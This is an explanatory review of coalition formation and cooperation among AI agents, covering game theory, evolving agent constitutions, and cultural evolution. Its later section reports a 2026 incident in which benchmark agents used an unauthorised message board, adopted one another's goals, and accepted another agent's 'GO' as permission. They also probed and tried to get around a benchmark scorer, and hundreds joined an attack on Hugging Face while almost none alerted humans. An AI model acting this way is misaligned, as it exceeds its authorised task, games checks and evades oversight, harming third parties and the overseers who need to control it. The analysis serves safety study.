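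Some games have no Nash-stable partition, as Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, show with two agents. The strong agent has an ability of 1 and the weak one has an ability of 0.4. A group performs as well as its best member, pays a coordination cost that rises with its size, and splits the rest equally:

| | Strong agent gets | Weak agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apart | 0.85 | 0.25 |
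| Together | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The weak agent wants to join the strong one, but once they are together, the strong agent wants to leave. Requiring consent would end this cycle, because the strong agent would refuse and both would stay alone. Payments wouldn't bring them together either, because their combined total falls from 1.10 to 0.63 when they join.

### A procedure for finding coalitions

These definitions describe which coalitions would last, but agents also have to find good ones. With 25 agents, there are $2^{25} - 1$ possible coalitions, or about 33.6 million. If no coalition may have more than three members, only 2,625 remain.

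Shehory and Kraus (1998), in *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, use such a limit in a procedure for agents that have to share out a list of tasks. No central planner is involved. In the version where each agent can join only one coalition, it works roughly as follows:

1. Each agent lists every coalition within the size limit that includes itself.
2. Agents contact one another and divide up the coalitions on their lists, so that each agent commits to evaluating some of them.
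3. Each agent works out which task each of its coalitions could do best and at what cost.
4. Each agent announces the coalition on its list with the lowest cost per member, and the agents choose the cheapest of those announced.
5. The chosen coalition takes its task. The agents remove its members and the task from their lists, update the remaining values, and return to step 4 until no useful coalition is left.

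The agents can stop early and keep the coalitions they have already formed. But choosing the coalition with the lowest cost per member first can lead to a higher total cost. Suppose four agents have to work in pairs. The pair A–B would cost 4, C–D would cost 10, and A–C and B–D would cost 5 each. The procedure picks A–B first, at 2 per member, which leaves only C–D, for a total of 14. Choosing A–C and B–D would have cost 10.

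According to Rahwan and Jennings in *Distributing Coalitional Value Calculations among Cooperative Agents*, the procedure's result is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible under the limit on coalition size. This guarantee doesn't extend to the best result without a limit, so the procedure may do badly on a task that needs a large team.

Rahwan and Jennings also found that negotiating how to divide the calculations was wasteful. With 25 agents, it led to about 478 million redundant calculations and 674 million bytes of messages. In their alternative, all agents put the possible coalitions in the same order, and each uses its position in a list of agents to work out its share of the calculations. This requires no messages and no duplicate work.

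Both procedures rely on agents to do their part honestly, but a selfish agent could overstate the value of the coalitions it wants to join. Rahwan and Jennings suggest that selfish agents would need an incentive to report truthfully, and leave the design of that incentive to later work. Shehory and Kraus's procedure also assigns agents to tasks without finding a way to divide the coalition's value that would persuade them to stay.

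### Groups that outgrow their members' effort

A group can benefit its members and still fall apart because they stop contributing. *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams* (Axtell, 2002) studies selfish agents that form teams on their own initiative. Teams improved welfare, but free-riding could make an equilibrium unstable, depending on the team's size and how it rewarded its members.

A small example shows why size matters. Suppose an agent produces 10 by working alone and 15 by working in a team. Working costs it 4 in either case, and a team splits its output equally. The table gives one member's payoff when all the others work:

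| Team size | Payoff for working | Payoff for not working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 11.25 |
| 5 | 11 | 12 |

In a team of three, each member gets back 5 of the 15 it produces, so working is worthwhile. In a team of four, it gets back only 3.75, so it does better by letting the others work. Once everyone reasons this way, the team produces nothing and its members leave to work alone, which gives each of them 6. They then have a reason to form small teams again.

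The team of three could still grow, because an outsider earning 6 alone would gain by joining and the members have no immediate reason to refuse. Each of the four would get 11 if they all kept working. Paying each member for its own output would remove the problem at any team size, but only if the team can measure what each member produced.

In Axtell's simulations, some teams lasted a long time and others were brief. Agents kept moving between teams, but in large enough populations the overall pattern of teams stayed steady. Axtell concludes that designers should not rely on individual agents reaching an equilibrium. A system could work well even if no particular team is stable, although a team's collapse in the middle of a job could still harm the principal whose agent belonged to it.

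### Switching partners

The possibility of leaving can also support cooperation, since an agent can drop a defector without paying for a fine.

Suppose agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section in pairs, and any agent that is exploited leaves its partner. A defector gets 5 and then has to find a new partner. If the defector spends one round searching and earns nothing in that round, it averages 2.5 per round, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating with the same partner every round. But if it finds another cooperator immediately, it gets 5 every round. Leaving deters defection only when defectors have trouble finding new partners, perhaps because most cooperators are already paired up or because other agents have heard about their past defections.

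*Fostering cooperation through dynamic coalition formation and partner switching* (Peleteiro, Burguillo and colleagues, 2013) combines coalitions with partner switching, in which agents can replace partners that treated them badly. In earlier models, which go back to one by Axelrod, each coalition had a leader that taxed members in return for benefits such as protection from cheats. Peleteiro and colleagues object that the leader keeps its income and makes the decisions for everyone. In their model, members decide together how to treat one another and how to treat outsiders. Agents also own resources that they can trade.

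Agents with both mechanisms earned up to 15 percent more than agents with only one, and up to 30 percent more than agents with neither. The gain depended on the network, how often agents switched partners and how plentiful resources were. When resources weren't scarce, more than 80 percent of agents became traders. More frequent switching led to fewer, larger coalitions, which could be a drawback where members share output equally and free-riding rises with size.

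### Learning to form a team

Agents can also learn whom to join and what to demand. Bachrach and colleagues trained independent reinforcement learners in two games where no agent could do a task alone. Each agent's weight represented how much of the required resources it could supply, and a team succeeded if its combined weight was large enough.

In Propose-Accept, one agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every proposed member accepts, the game ends and each receives the proposed share. If any member declines, the game picks a new proposer at random. In Team-Patches, agents move around a grid with several coloured patches and form a team by standing on the same patch. Each agent demands a share of the reward, and the game ends when the agents on a patch have enough combined weight and their demands total no more than the reward.

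The learners did better than bots the researchers had hand-designed from game-theoretic principles. The learners' rewards were also close to the Shapley value in both games, although nobody had trained them to be fair. The researchers trained a network of similar size to predict Shapley values directly, and concluded that limited network capacity did not cause the small differences from the Shapley value in Propose-Accept.

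Agents' average rewards can match their Shapley values even when they divide each reward unfairly. Suppose the three agents in the crate example play Propose-Accept and don't mind waiting. Before anyone knows who will propose next, each expects 30 on average. A proposer therefore only needs to offer 30 to one partner, and can keep 60 and give the third agent nothing. Over many games, each agent averages $\frac{1}{3} \times 60 + \frac{1}{3} \times 30 = 30$, which is its Shapley value.

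Binding agreements also protect these teams from the problem of the empty core. In an open market, the agent left out could make a better offer, but here the game ends as soon as a team agrees.

Bachrach and colleagues also examined how an agent's position on the grid affected its reward. The Shapley value does not account for position because it depends only on what each coalition can earn.

### Alliances against a third player

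Some coalitions can gain only at another agent's expense. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so if there are only two players, they have nothing to gain by cooperating. With three players, two can ally against the third. But forming the alliance may itself be a social dilemma, which *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) calls an alliance dilemma.

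The prisoner's dilemma becomes one if a third player, whose policy is fixed, pays for whatever the other two receive:

| Choices of the two possible allies | Their payoffs | Third player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | −6 |
| One defects | 5 and 0 | −5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | −2 |

Each row adds up to zero, but the two allies still face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma between themselves, so independent learners tend to end up with 1 each.

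The paper shows that alliance dilemmas arise often in randomly generated games and that learners that follow only their own payoffs fail to achieve reasonable outcomes in them. The researchers therefore let agents sign contracts with one another. A contract that rules out defection makes the payoff of 5 unavailable, so the alliance becomes worthwhile for both allies.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players make deals before each turn and then move at the same time, and nothing in the rules forces them to keep their promises. In 2022, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind gave Diplomacy-playing agents a way to agree on joint plans, and these agents beat agents that couldn't negotiate.

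That result assumed that all agents kept their agreements. When Kramár's team added agents that would break an agreement if they benefited from doing so, these agents had an advantage over the honest ones. The advantage shrank dramatically when honest agents punished anyone who broke an agreement. Punishment may be less of a burden in Diplomacy than in the public goods game, because a player can take territory from the agent it punishes.

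### Coalitions of language-model agents

Guo, Wu and Yiu's April 2026 study is among the first to treat coalition formation among language-model agents as a hedonic game. It gave six agents questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models.

The agents started each episode partitioned into groups and considered one at a time whether to move to another group. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers then asked each agent whether it would prefer any other group or working alone, and counted the partition as Nash-stable if every agent preferred to stay. They ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions, or 2,400 in total.

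The proposed method, Coalition-of-Thought (CoalT), is a prompt that asks the agent to list what each group's members can do, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would perform, consider the overhead of coordination, and then state a preference. The baselines included a direct question, chain-of-thought prompting (which asks the model to reason step by step) and self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several chains of thought.

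| Condition | Stable partitions | Same preference when asked again | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | not reported | 58% |
| Greedy choice of the highest payoff per member | 52.1% | 71% | 69% |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Chain of thought | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Self-consistency | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
| CoalT | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

CoalT raised stability by 31.4 percentage points compared with asking the question directly and by 14.8 points compared with ordinary chain of thought. Groups that used only GPT-4 or only Claude were more stable than mixed groups but answered fewer questions correctly. Stability with CoalT fell from 82.3 percent for four agents to 57.2 percent for ten.

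A bigger problem is that the study's payoff formula favors working alone. A group's value is the average of its best score in each of the three skills, minus a coordination cost of $0.15k^{1.3}$ for $k$ members, and each member gets an equal share. With the reported scores, every agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in any group of two or more, so the only Nash-stable partition is six agents working separately. Yet the groups that formed under CoalT averaged 2.1 members.

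So the 73.2 percent measures whether the models said they wanted to stay, not whether staying gave them the highest payoff. Guo and colleagues partly accept this, arguing that agents that consistently prefer worse groups can still produce stable partitions. The models may also have had good reasons to prefer groups, because the formula could exaggerate the burden of coordination. But in that case, the result is evidence that CoalT makes models' answers more consistent, and only weak evidence that it helps them find coalitions that serve their interests.

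The study's theorems don't close this gap. The first guarantees that a Nash-stable partition exists, on four conditions:

- Any two groups that an agent values differently must differ by at least $\delta$ in its payoff.
- Any move that benefits the agent making it must also raise the total value of all the groups.
- Replacing a member with one that is at least as good at every skill must never lower a group's value.
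- Agents must reliably recognise the better of two groups when the payoffs differ by more than $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is less than $\delta/2$.

Guo and colleagues put $\delta$ at about 0.08 and $\epsilon$ between 0.14 and 0.22, so they acknowledge that the last condition fails. By their formula, the first condition also fails. The stronger GPT-4 agent would get 0.185 with one of the Claude agents and 0.190 with the other, a difference of only 0.005.

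Their second theorem drops the requirement on $\epsilon$ and gives a lower bound on the probability of stability. It assumes that each decision is independent of the others. With five difficult decisions at 86 percent consistency and ten easy ones at 98 percent, the bound is

$$0.86^5 \times 0.98^{10} \times 0.90 \approx 0.35$$

The observed 73.2 percent is well above this. But the comparison is not an independent test of the theory, because the researchers estimated the factor of 0.90 from their own episodes, as the share of consistent episodes that ended in stability.

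The experiment left out several difficulties that agents would face in open settings. The same six agents took part throughout an episode, and any of them could enter a group without its members' consent. They couldn't bargain over shares or offer payments to attract a partner, and the framework assumes they state their preferences truthfully. The researchers also checked only for moves by one agent at a time. In the crate example, an equal split among all three agents would pass that test because an agent that leaves alone earns nothing, but any two could leave together and earn 45 each.

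## Goals that agents rewrite, copy and pass on

When agents choose their partners, they also affect which goals survive. If other agents refuse to trade with a selfish agent, it earns little, and anyone who copies agents according to their earnings will pass it over. But an agent that gives away less keeps more for its own growth, so copying can also favour selfish goals.

### Preferences that others can see

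Economists have asked the same question about human preferences. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explain Reciprocal Behavior in a Simple Strategic Game* (1995), Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari let preferences evolve indirectly. A player's preferences determine its actions, its actions help determine its material payoff, and players with higher material payoffs leave more descendants. A player that cares about something other than its own material payoff can still leave the most descendants if its preferences lead others to treat it better.

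Suppose some players of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, called matchers, prefer to cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. Everyone can see who the matchers are. Two matchers get 3 each, while any pair that includes a selfish player gets 1 each. Matchers therefore never earn less than selfish players, and they earn more whenever they meet each other. Their visible preference works as a commitment. A selfish player could promise to cooperate, but its partner would know that it gains by breaking the promise.

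A hidden preference gives no such protection. Suppose players recognise a partner's type with probability $q$, and matchers cooperate when they can't tell. A lone selfish player among matchers gets 1 when its partner recognises it and 5 otherwise, for an average of $5 - 4q$. Matchers get 3 from each other, so they can keep selfish players out only if $q$ is above 1/2. This is the same threshold as for permanent retaliation in the repeated game, with the risk of recognition replacing future punishment. It is harder for matchers to spread among selfish players. A lone matcher there averages $q$, which is less than the 1 that selfish players get from each other unless recognition is perfect.

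Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied two-player games in general. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in this prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. If they can't, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game played for material payoffs, which here means mutual defection.

Designers of AI agents can choose how visible the agents' preferences are, as Chassang (2026) points out in *Interactive Alignment*, whereas people can't easily choose this for their own preferences.

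### A farm economy with written goals

Sylvain Chassang, an economist at Princeton, asks whether a population of AI agents would keep providing for people if people wrote the agents' initial goals and then lost control over them. His agents run farms. Each has a constitution, a written list of principles that a language model consults whenever the agent makes a decision. A round of the simulated economy goes as follows:

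1. Each farm grows either barley or hops, and its agent picks one of two seeds to plant.
2. The program pairs barley farms with hops farms at random. Each agent sees its partner's constitution and decides whether to trade. If both agree, they can brew beer. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. Each agent decides how much of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
4. Each agent revises its constitution in light of what happened that round.
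5. Some farms close. New farms go to existing owners with probability in proportion to their investment, and each new farm inherits its owner's constitution.

Sharing slows the growth of both the farm that shares and the whole group. A population of generous farms ends up with less to invest, so the agents have no collective interest in keeping the rule. In the public goods game, by contrast, four contributors end up richer than four free-riders.

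To analyse this, Chassang replaces each constitution with a type $x$, which sends a fixed share $s_x$ of its beer to humans and accepts some partners but not others. If each farm can produce one unit of beer and $m_x$ is the proportion of its matches that lead to a trade, its average investment is $f_x = (1 - s_x)\,m_x$. With $\mu_x$ for the type's share of the population and $\bar f$ for the average investment, the population changes according to the replicator equation:

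$$\frac{d\mu_x}{dt} = \mu_x\,\frac{f_x - \bar f}{\bar f}$$

A type of farm spreads if it invests more than the average and declines if it invests less. Suppose 90 percent of farms are altruists that share half their beer and trade with anyone, and 10 percent are selfish. Altruists invest 0.5 each and selfish farms invest 1, so the average is 0.55. Selfish farms therefore get $0.1/0.55$, or about 18 percent, of the new farms. They continue to invest more than the average, so the altruists eventually disappear.

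### Why chains of enforcement unravel

Altruists could enforce sharing by refusing to trade with farms that don't share. A lone selfish farm would then produce nothing. But a farm that shares and trades with everyone would do just as well as the enforcers, because nobody punishes it for being lenient, so its type can persist. Once selfish farms appear, the lenient farms do better than the enforcers because they have more partners, and the selfish farms have someone to trade with.

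Adding a further rule, to refuse anyone who trades with non-sharers, only moves the problem up a level. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population with these rules doesn't reliably recover after a few agents of another type appear. The proof starts with the highest-order rule that any farm in the population follows. Since no farm checks whether its partners follow that rule, a mutant can drop it without losing any trades, and may gain some, so the mutant's share of the population never falls relative to that of the type it came from. Once the top rule is gone, the one below it is vulnerable in the same way.

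A recursive rule closes this gap. A norm enforcer shares its beer and refuses any partner whose constitution is weaker than its own, including a partner that lacks this very rule. If mutants make up a fraction $\epsilon$ of the population, norm enforcers trade only with each other and invest $(1-s)(1-\epsilon)$ each. Mutants can trade only among themselves, so they invest at most $\epsilon$. The norm enforcers therefore win whenever

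$$\epsilon < \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If they share half their beer, they can repel any single type of invader that makes up less than a third of the population.

### Why the recursive rule still fails

In the same calculation, selfish farms can take over once they exceed a third of the population, but norm enforcers need more than two thirds. An all-selfish population is evolutionarily stable too, and it is harder to displace than one made up entirely of norm enforcers.

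With continuing mutation in a finite population, this difference decides the outcome. Suppose there are $N$ farms, of which $k$ are selfish and the rest are norm enforcers, and that one farm closes and one opens at each step. The odds that the farm that closes is selfish are $k$ to $N-k$. The odds that the new farm is selfish are $k^2$ to $(1-s)(N-k)^2$, because each type's total investment depends on its numbers and on how often its members meet one another. The chance that the number of selfish farms falls, divided by the chance that it rises, is then

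$$\frac{k\,(1-s)(N-k)^2}{(N-k)\,k^2} = (1-s)\,\frac{N-k}{k}$$

From these ratios, a standard formula gives the probability that one mutant's type eventually takes over the whole population:

$$\varphi_{\text{selfish}} = \left(\frac{1}{2-s}\right)^{N-1} \qquad \varphi_{\text{enforcer}} = \left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}$$

If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population is nearly always all one type, and the time it spends as each type is proportional to that type's chance of taking over. The long-run share of norm enforcers is therefore

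$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{enforcer}}}{\varphi_{\text{enforcer}} + \varphi_{\text{selfish}}} = \frac{(1-s)^{N-1}}{1 + (1-s)^{N-1}} \leq (1-s)^{N-1}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $N = 10$, a lone selfish farm takes over about once in 38 attempts, and a lone norm enforcer about once in 19,683. If mutation rates are equal, the enforcers' long-run share is about 0.2 percent. This is probably an overestimate, since there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it once it is lost.

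But this result concerns the very long run. With 100 farms, the chance that a lone selfish mutant takes over is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so a population that starts with norm enforcers and rarely mutates could keep them for an extremely long time. A large population can collapse quickly only if many farms change at about the same time.

### A rule that gives way

Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic norm enforcer, which behaves like a selfish farm while its type is scarce. Once its type makes up at least half the population, it stops trading with other types. It starts sharing only above a higher threshold, which must be at least $1/(2-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the most it ever shares. If $\bar s$ is 0.5, the minimum threshold is two thirds of the population. At that threshold, a farm that shared half would invest $0.5 \times 2/3 = 1/3$, the same as a selfish farm that can trade with only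 a third of the population.

Pragmatic enforcers therefore never invest less than selfish farms, and Chassang proves that when mutations are rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. However, humans get nothing from these farms while the farms are in the minority. The proof considers only two types, but when Chassang added unconditional altruists and computed the long-run populations numerically, pragmatic enforcement still lasted much better than the other rules.

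### What the language models did

The simulation used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to make decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds, with ten runs for each of four initial constitutions. Every constitution instructed the agent to avoid rotten seeds and return at least half its beer to humans. The enforcer constitution also banned trading with anyone who didn't commit to returning at least 40 percent. The norm enforcer constitution further required partners to apply the same rule to their own partners. The pragmatic constitution relaxed these trading restrictions if farms had sent less than 40 percent of their beer to humans in the previous round. It also lowered the agent's own minimum return from half to 30 percent if its partner had no commitment to share.

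| Initial constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

The order of the shares matches the theory, but norm enforcers sent humans hardly any more beer than ordinary enforcers because they refused so many trades. A farm that refuses a trade also loses beer itself, whereas a donor that withholds help from a defector keeps what it would have given. Pragmatic enforcers did send more beer, but with ten runs each the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The shares came out in the same order in ten runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

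Sharing declined under all four constitutions, falling to about 6 percent across the first three in the last 20 rounds. It stayed higher under the pragmatic constitution but kept falling there too. Few agents became openly selfish. Their commitments to humans grew weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes on growth and seed yields. Refusals to trade lasted longer than sharing, so late in the runs farms were still turning partners away even though humans received little of the beer.

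Random rewriting may have contributed more to this decline than selection did. A constitution can hold ten principles and is the agent's only memory. In each round, the program had a 25 percent chance of picking one of a farm's ten slots at random and having the model rewrite it using only that round's events. Any given principle therefore had a 2.5 percent chance of being lost each round, and only about an 8 percent chance of lasting 100 rounds. If farms shared half their beer until they lost the sharing principle and none afterwards, they would share about 18 percent on average over the whole run, even if every farm grew at the same rate. The altruists actually shared 13.9 percent.

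This is a rough estimate, because a rewritten principle could still mention humans, and the agents also revised their whole constitutions every round. But forgetting could plausibly account for most of the altruists' decline. It could also explain part of the other constitutions' success. They mentioned returning beer to humans in more than one principle, so the idea could survive the loss of one. Assigning new farms at random would show how much selection adds, but Chassang reports no such run.

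### False constitutions

All of this assumes that agents can see one another's constitutions, and no agent in the simulation could show its partner a false one. The paper is inconsistent about whether partners in the main runs saw the full text or a summary of the relevant rules.

Suppose a selfish farm could display a norm enforcer's constitution and keep all its beer. If partners detect the deception with probability $q$, the impostor trades in a fraction $1-q$ of its matches and invests all it makes, while each honest enforcer invests $1-s$. The impostor dies out only if

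$$1 - q < 1 - s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > s$$

The more of its beer a population shares, the larger the fraction of such impostors it must catch. It must catch more than half if it shares half its beer, and more than 80 percent if it shares 80 percent. If partners never detect impostors, the recursive rule protects sharing no better than simple altruism does.

Chassang notes that Anthropic gives significant details about the constitution of its Claude models, but that it may be hard to check whether an agent applies such a document at every key decision, especially without exposing the company's private information. He suggests that agents could instead judge one another by their observed choices. This would be closer to relying on reputation, with the same problems of missing reports and false accusations.

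Chassang acknowledges that refusing to trade with selfish agents also can't work as enforcement if production becomes so concentrated that a selfish agent no longer needs partners.

### Copying the agents that earn most

Language-model agents can also pass on strategies by cultural evolution, in which new agents learn from earlier ones that did well. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment on this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. In their donor game, an agent could give away part of its resources, and the recipient got twice that amount. Donors received some information about how the recipient had treated others. After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

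Keeping the richer half favours stinginess within a group, just as copying the top scorers in a public goods group favours free-riders. Generosity can spread only if donors give less to recipients that were stingy. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents managed this much better than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than GPT-4o. Only the Claude groups benefited when agents could also spend resources to punish others. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so small initial differences could affect what later generations inherited. All three models are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

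Newer systems copy more than a strategy for one game. Chassang's farms pass on whole constitutions, and agents in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) pass on the prompts that determine when they act and what they do. These agents take turns working on a shared problem. At each step, every agent whose conditions for acting are met enters an auction with a fixed bid. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward from the task.

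Suppose a planner bids 1, an executor bids 3, and a verifier bids 4 and completes a task worth 10:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Executor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Verifier | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The planner never receives the task reward directly, but it still gains because another agent paid to work on the problem from the state the planner left it in. Agents also pay regular rent. When an agent's wealth falls below zero, the system replaces it with an amended version. Wealthy agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

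On a set of mathematics problems, a population built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9 percent correct to 57.0 percent in its best run, but averaged only 43.9 percent across runs. The reported score for the same model working without restrictions was 51.9 percent. When Qi and colleagues changed the rent or the size of the rewards, the average fell to between 39.0 and 41.8 percent, so the method depends on setting both well.

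Payment between agents solves part of the problem with copying top scorers, because it gives an agent credit for making others productive. An agent that led others into dead ends could profit for a while, but the agents that paid it would tend to go bankrupt. However, the experiments measure success at tasks that all the agents contribute to, and the reward comes from completing them, so the results don't show whether wealth-based selection would favour cooperation between agents whose principals want different things.

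### Goals that spread by message

Agents may also take up one another's goals even when no agent or prompt is copied. The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. Agents that were stuck, often because their tasks were impossible, found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

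OpenAI published the agents' reasoning in a report on its own investigation. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research also published the agents' reasoning, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access and information that might help the group. One observed that its task was originally a benchmark challenge but that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Another recognised that the attack was outside its task, but justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and that its peers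 were "doing it".

Agents also accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. In one case, an agent paused because it thought its next step was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

Some agents risked or gave up their own runs to help the group learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, because some experiments could succeed only if an agent submitted its work or risked a crash. Reciprocity can't easily explain this, because nobody could repay an agent after its run had ended. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents called such help altruistic, and noticed none trying to free-ride on the group's research.

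But the volunteers often sacrificed less than it seems. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many volunteers believed that the scorer would reject their work anyway because they had already seen the answer. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run after reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed these experiments cancelled its own experiment shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

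The reasons that agents gave for joining the attack also point mostly to their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
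| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the agent's target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents kept their original objective and thought the group's project would help them get a passing score, and about a fifth also wanted to help their peers.

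Chassang regards the incident as evidence that goals and beliefs can evolve as memes, Richard Dawkins's term for ideas that spread by copying. He acknowledges that the reports don't suggest that agents made full copies of themselves, but they do show ideas passing between agents. For example, an early participant believed that the scorer would check how each agent had found its answer, and later agents accepted this and kept working to get around a check that OpenAI had not used. This false belief spread widely without raising anyone's score, whereas a constitution in the farm economy spreads because its owners grow faster. The incident is therefore better evidence of copying than of selection by success.

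### Rival explanations

The agents' training may have taught them to defer to other agents. Anderson attributes this view to OpenAI in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. OpenAI trains some agents to work as subordinates of an agent that assigns them tasks. In its own account of the incident, OpenAI says only that unauthorised communication probably began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. If deference explains the "GO" episode, the agent was following an instruction from the wrong source more than adopting a new goal.

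Agents in the same situation may also reach the same conclusion without persuading one another. These agents were similar models working on similar tasks with the same obstacles, and some independently invented the same conventions. Wijk and colleagues suggest this shared context also helped the agents understand messages that would have meant little to an outsider.

Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so its users may have been unusually open to what they read there. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The board may have given these agents a justification for cheating, which they were already inclined to do.

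A researcher could separate these explanations by giving identical agents the same technical information and varying whether they also saw peers' goals, instructions or appeals for help. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the main model involved because they had no access to it. Their evidence comes from what agents wrote while reasoning, which may not fully reflect why the agents acted.

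OpenAI quotes one agent that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's systems, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Such refusals seem to have been uncommon. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none of them did either.

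Peers could restrain an agent as well as encourage it. When one agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. This influence depends on which agents happen to answer, and both agents belonged to a group that was already using systems it had broken into.

Anderson expects groups like this to drift towards more ambitious goals as agents become more capable. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck working alone and recruit others, and the groups that survive attempts to shut them down will tend to have the most persistent goals. He concedes that the incident is mixed evidence, since the group mostly kept to the modest aim of passing a benchmark.

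OpenAI says it is building training environments to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stick to their original tasks when other agents try to persuade them otherwise. This training should make it harder for agents to pass goals to one another, but it could also make them less willing to compromise. For example, the Claude agents that sabotaged one another over a programming language were sticking to their assigned goals.

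## How well cooperation survives new partners, larger groups and stronger models

Most of the learning agents described so far played their final games with the partners they had trained with. Good results in those games are weak evidence that an agent will do well with new partners, because very different policies can earn the same scores with familiar ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always cooperate earn 3 each per round, and so do two agents that play tit-for-tat. But over 20 rounds against an agent that always defects, the agent that always cooperates earns nothing, while the tit-for-tat player earns 19.

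Researchers can expose such differences by changing one of four things:

- **Partners.** Agents may have learned habits that work only with each other.
- **The group.** A larger or more densely connected group can make free-riding harder to notice or answer.
- **Incentives.** Rewards may change in scale, which is the problem DRIVE addresses, or users may start switching to whichever agents earn most.
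- **Ability.** A more capable agent may find a profitable defection that weaker agents missed. Perolat's harvesters kept their commons healthy only until they became good at harvesting.

### Training together, then meeting strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 tests that keep the world the agents trained in but replace some of their partners with bots they have never met. The agents can't learn during the tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this design, so a drop in performance reflects unfamiliar partners rather than unfamiliar surroundings.

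"Resident" tests check whether trained agents keep cooperating when a smaller number of unfamiliar bots join them. In "visitor" tests, the bots are the majority, and a trained agent has to work out their customs and fit in. A "universalization" test fills every place with copies of one agent, which causes trouble if that agent relies on others to do a different job. Hughes's guilty agents would probably struggle here, because they split into cleaners and apple pickers in Cleanup, and five copies of an apple picker would leave the river dirty.

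The team trained agents with three algorithms in 21 worlds, for a billion steps each. In every world that wasn't purely competitive, they also trained prosocial versions that shared their rewards. In Stag Hunt, two of the three prosocial types did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training but scored closer to random play when they met the bots. These prosocial agents had only practised with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

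Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones overall, but in Cleanup they were the only agents that learned to do significantly better than random. The main score counts only what the tested agents earn. The bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents, so the prosocial agents' lower scores partly reflect the help they gave to unfamiliar partners.

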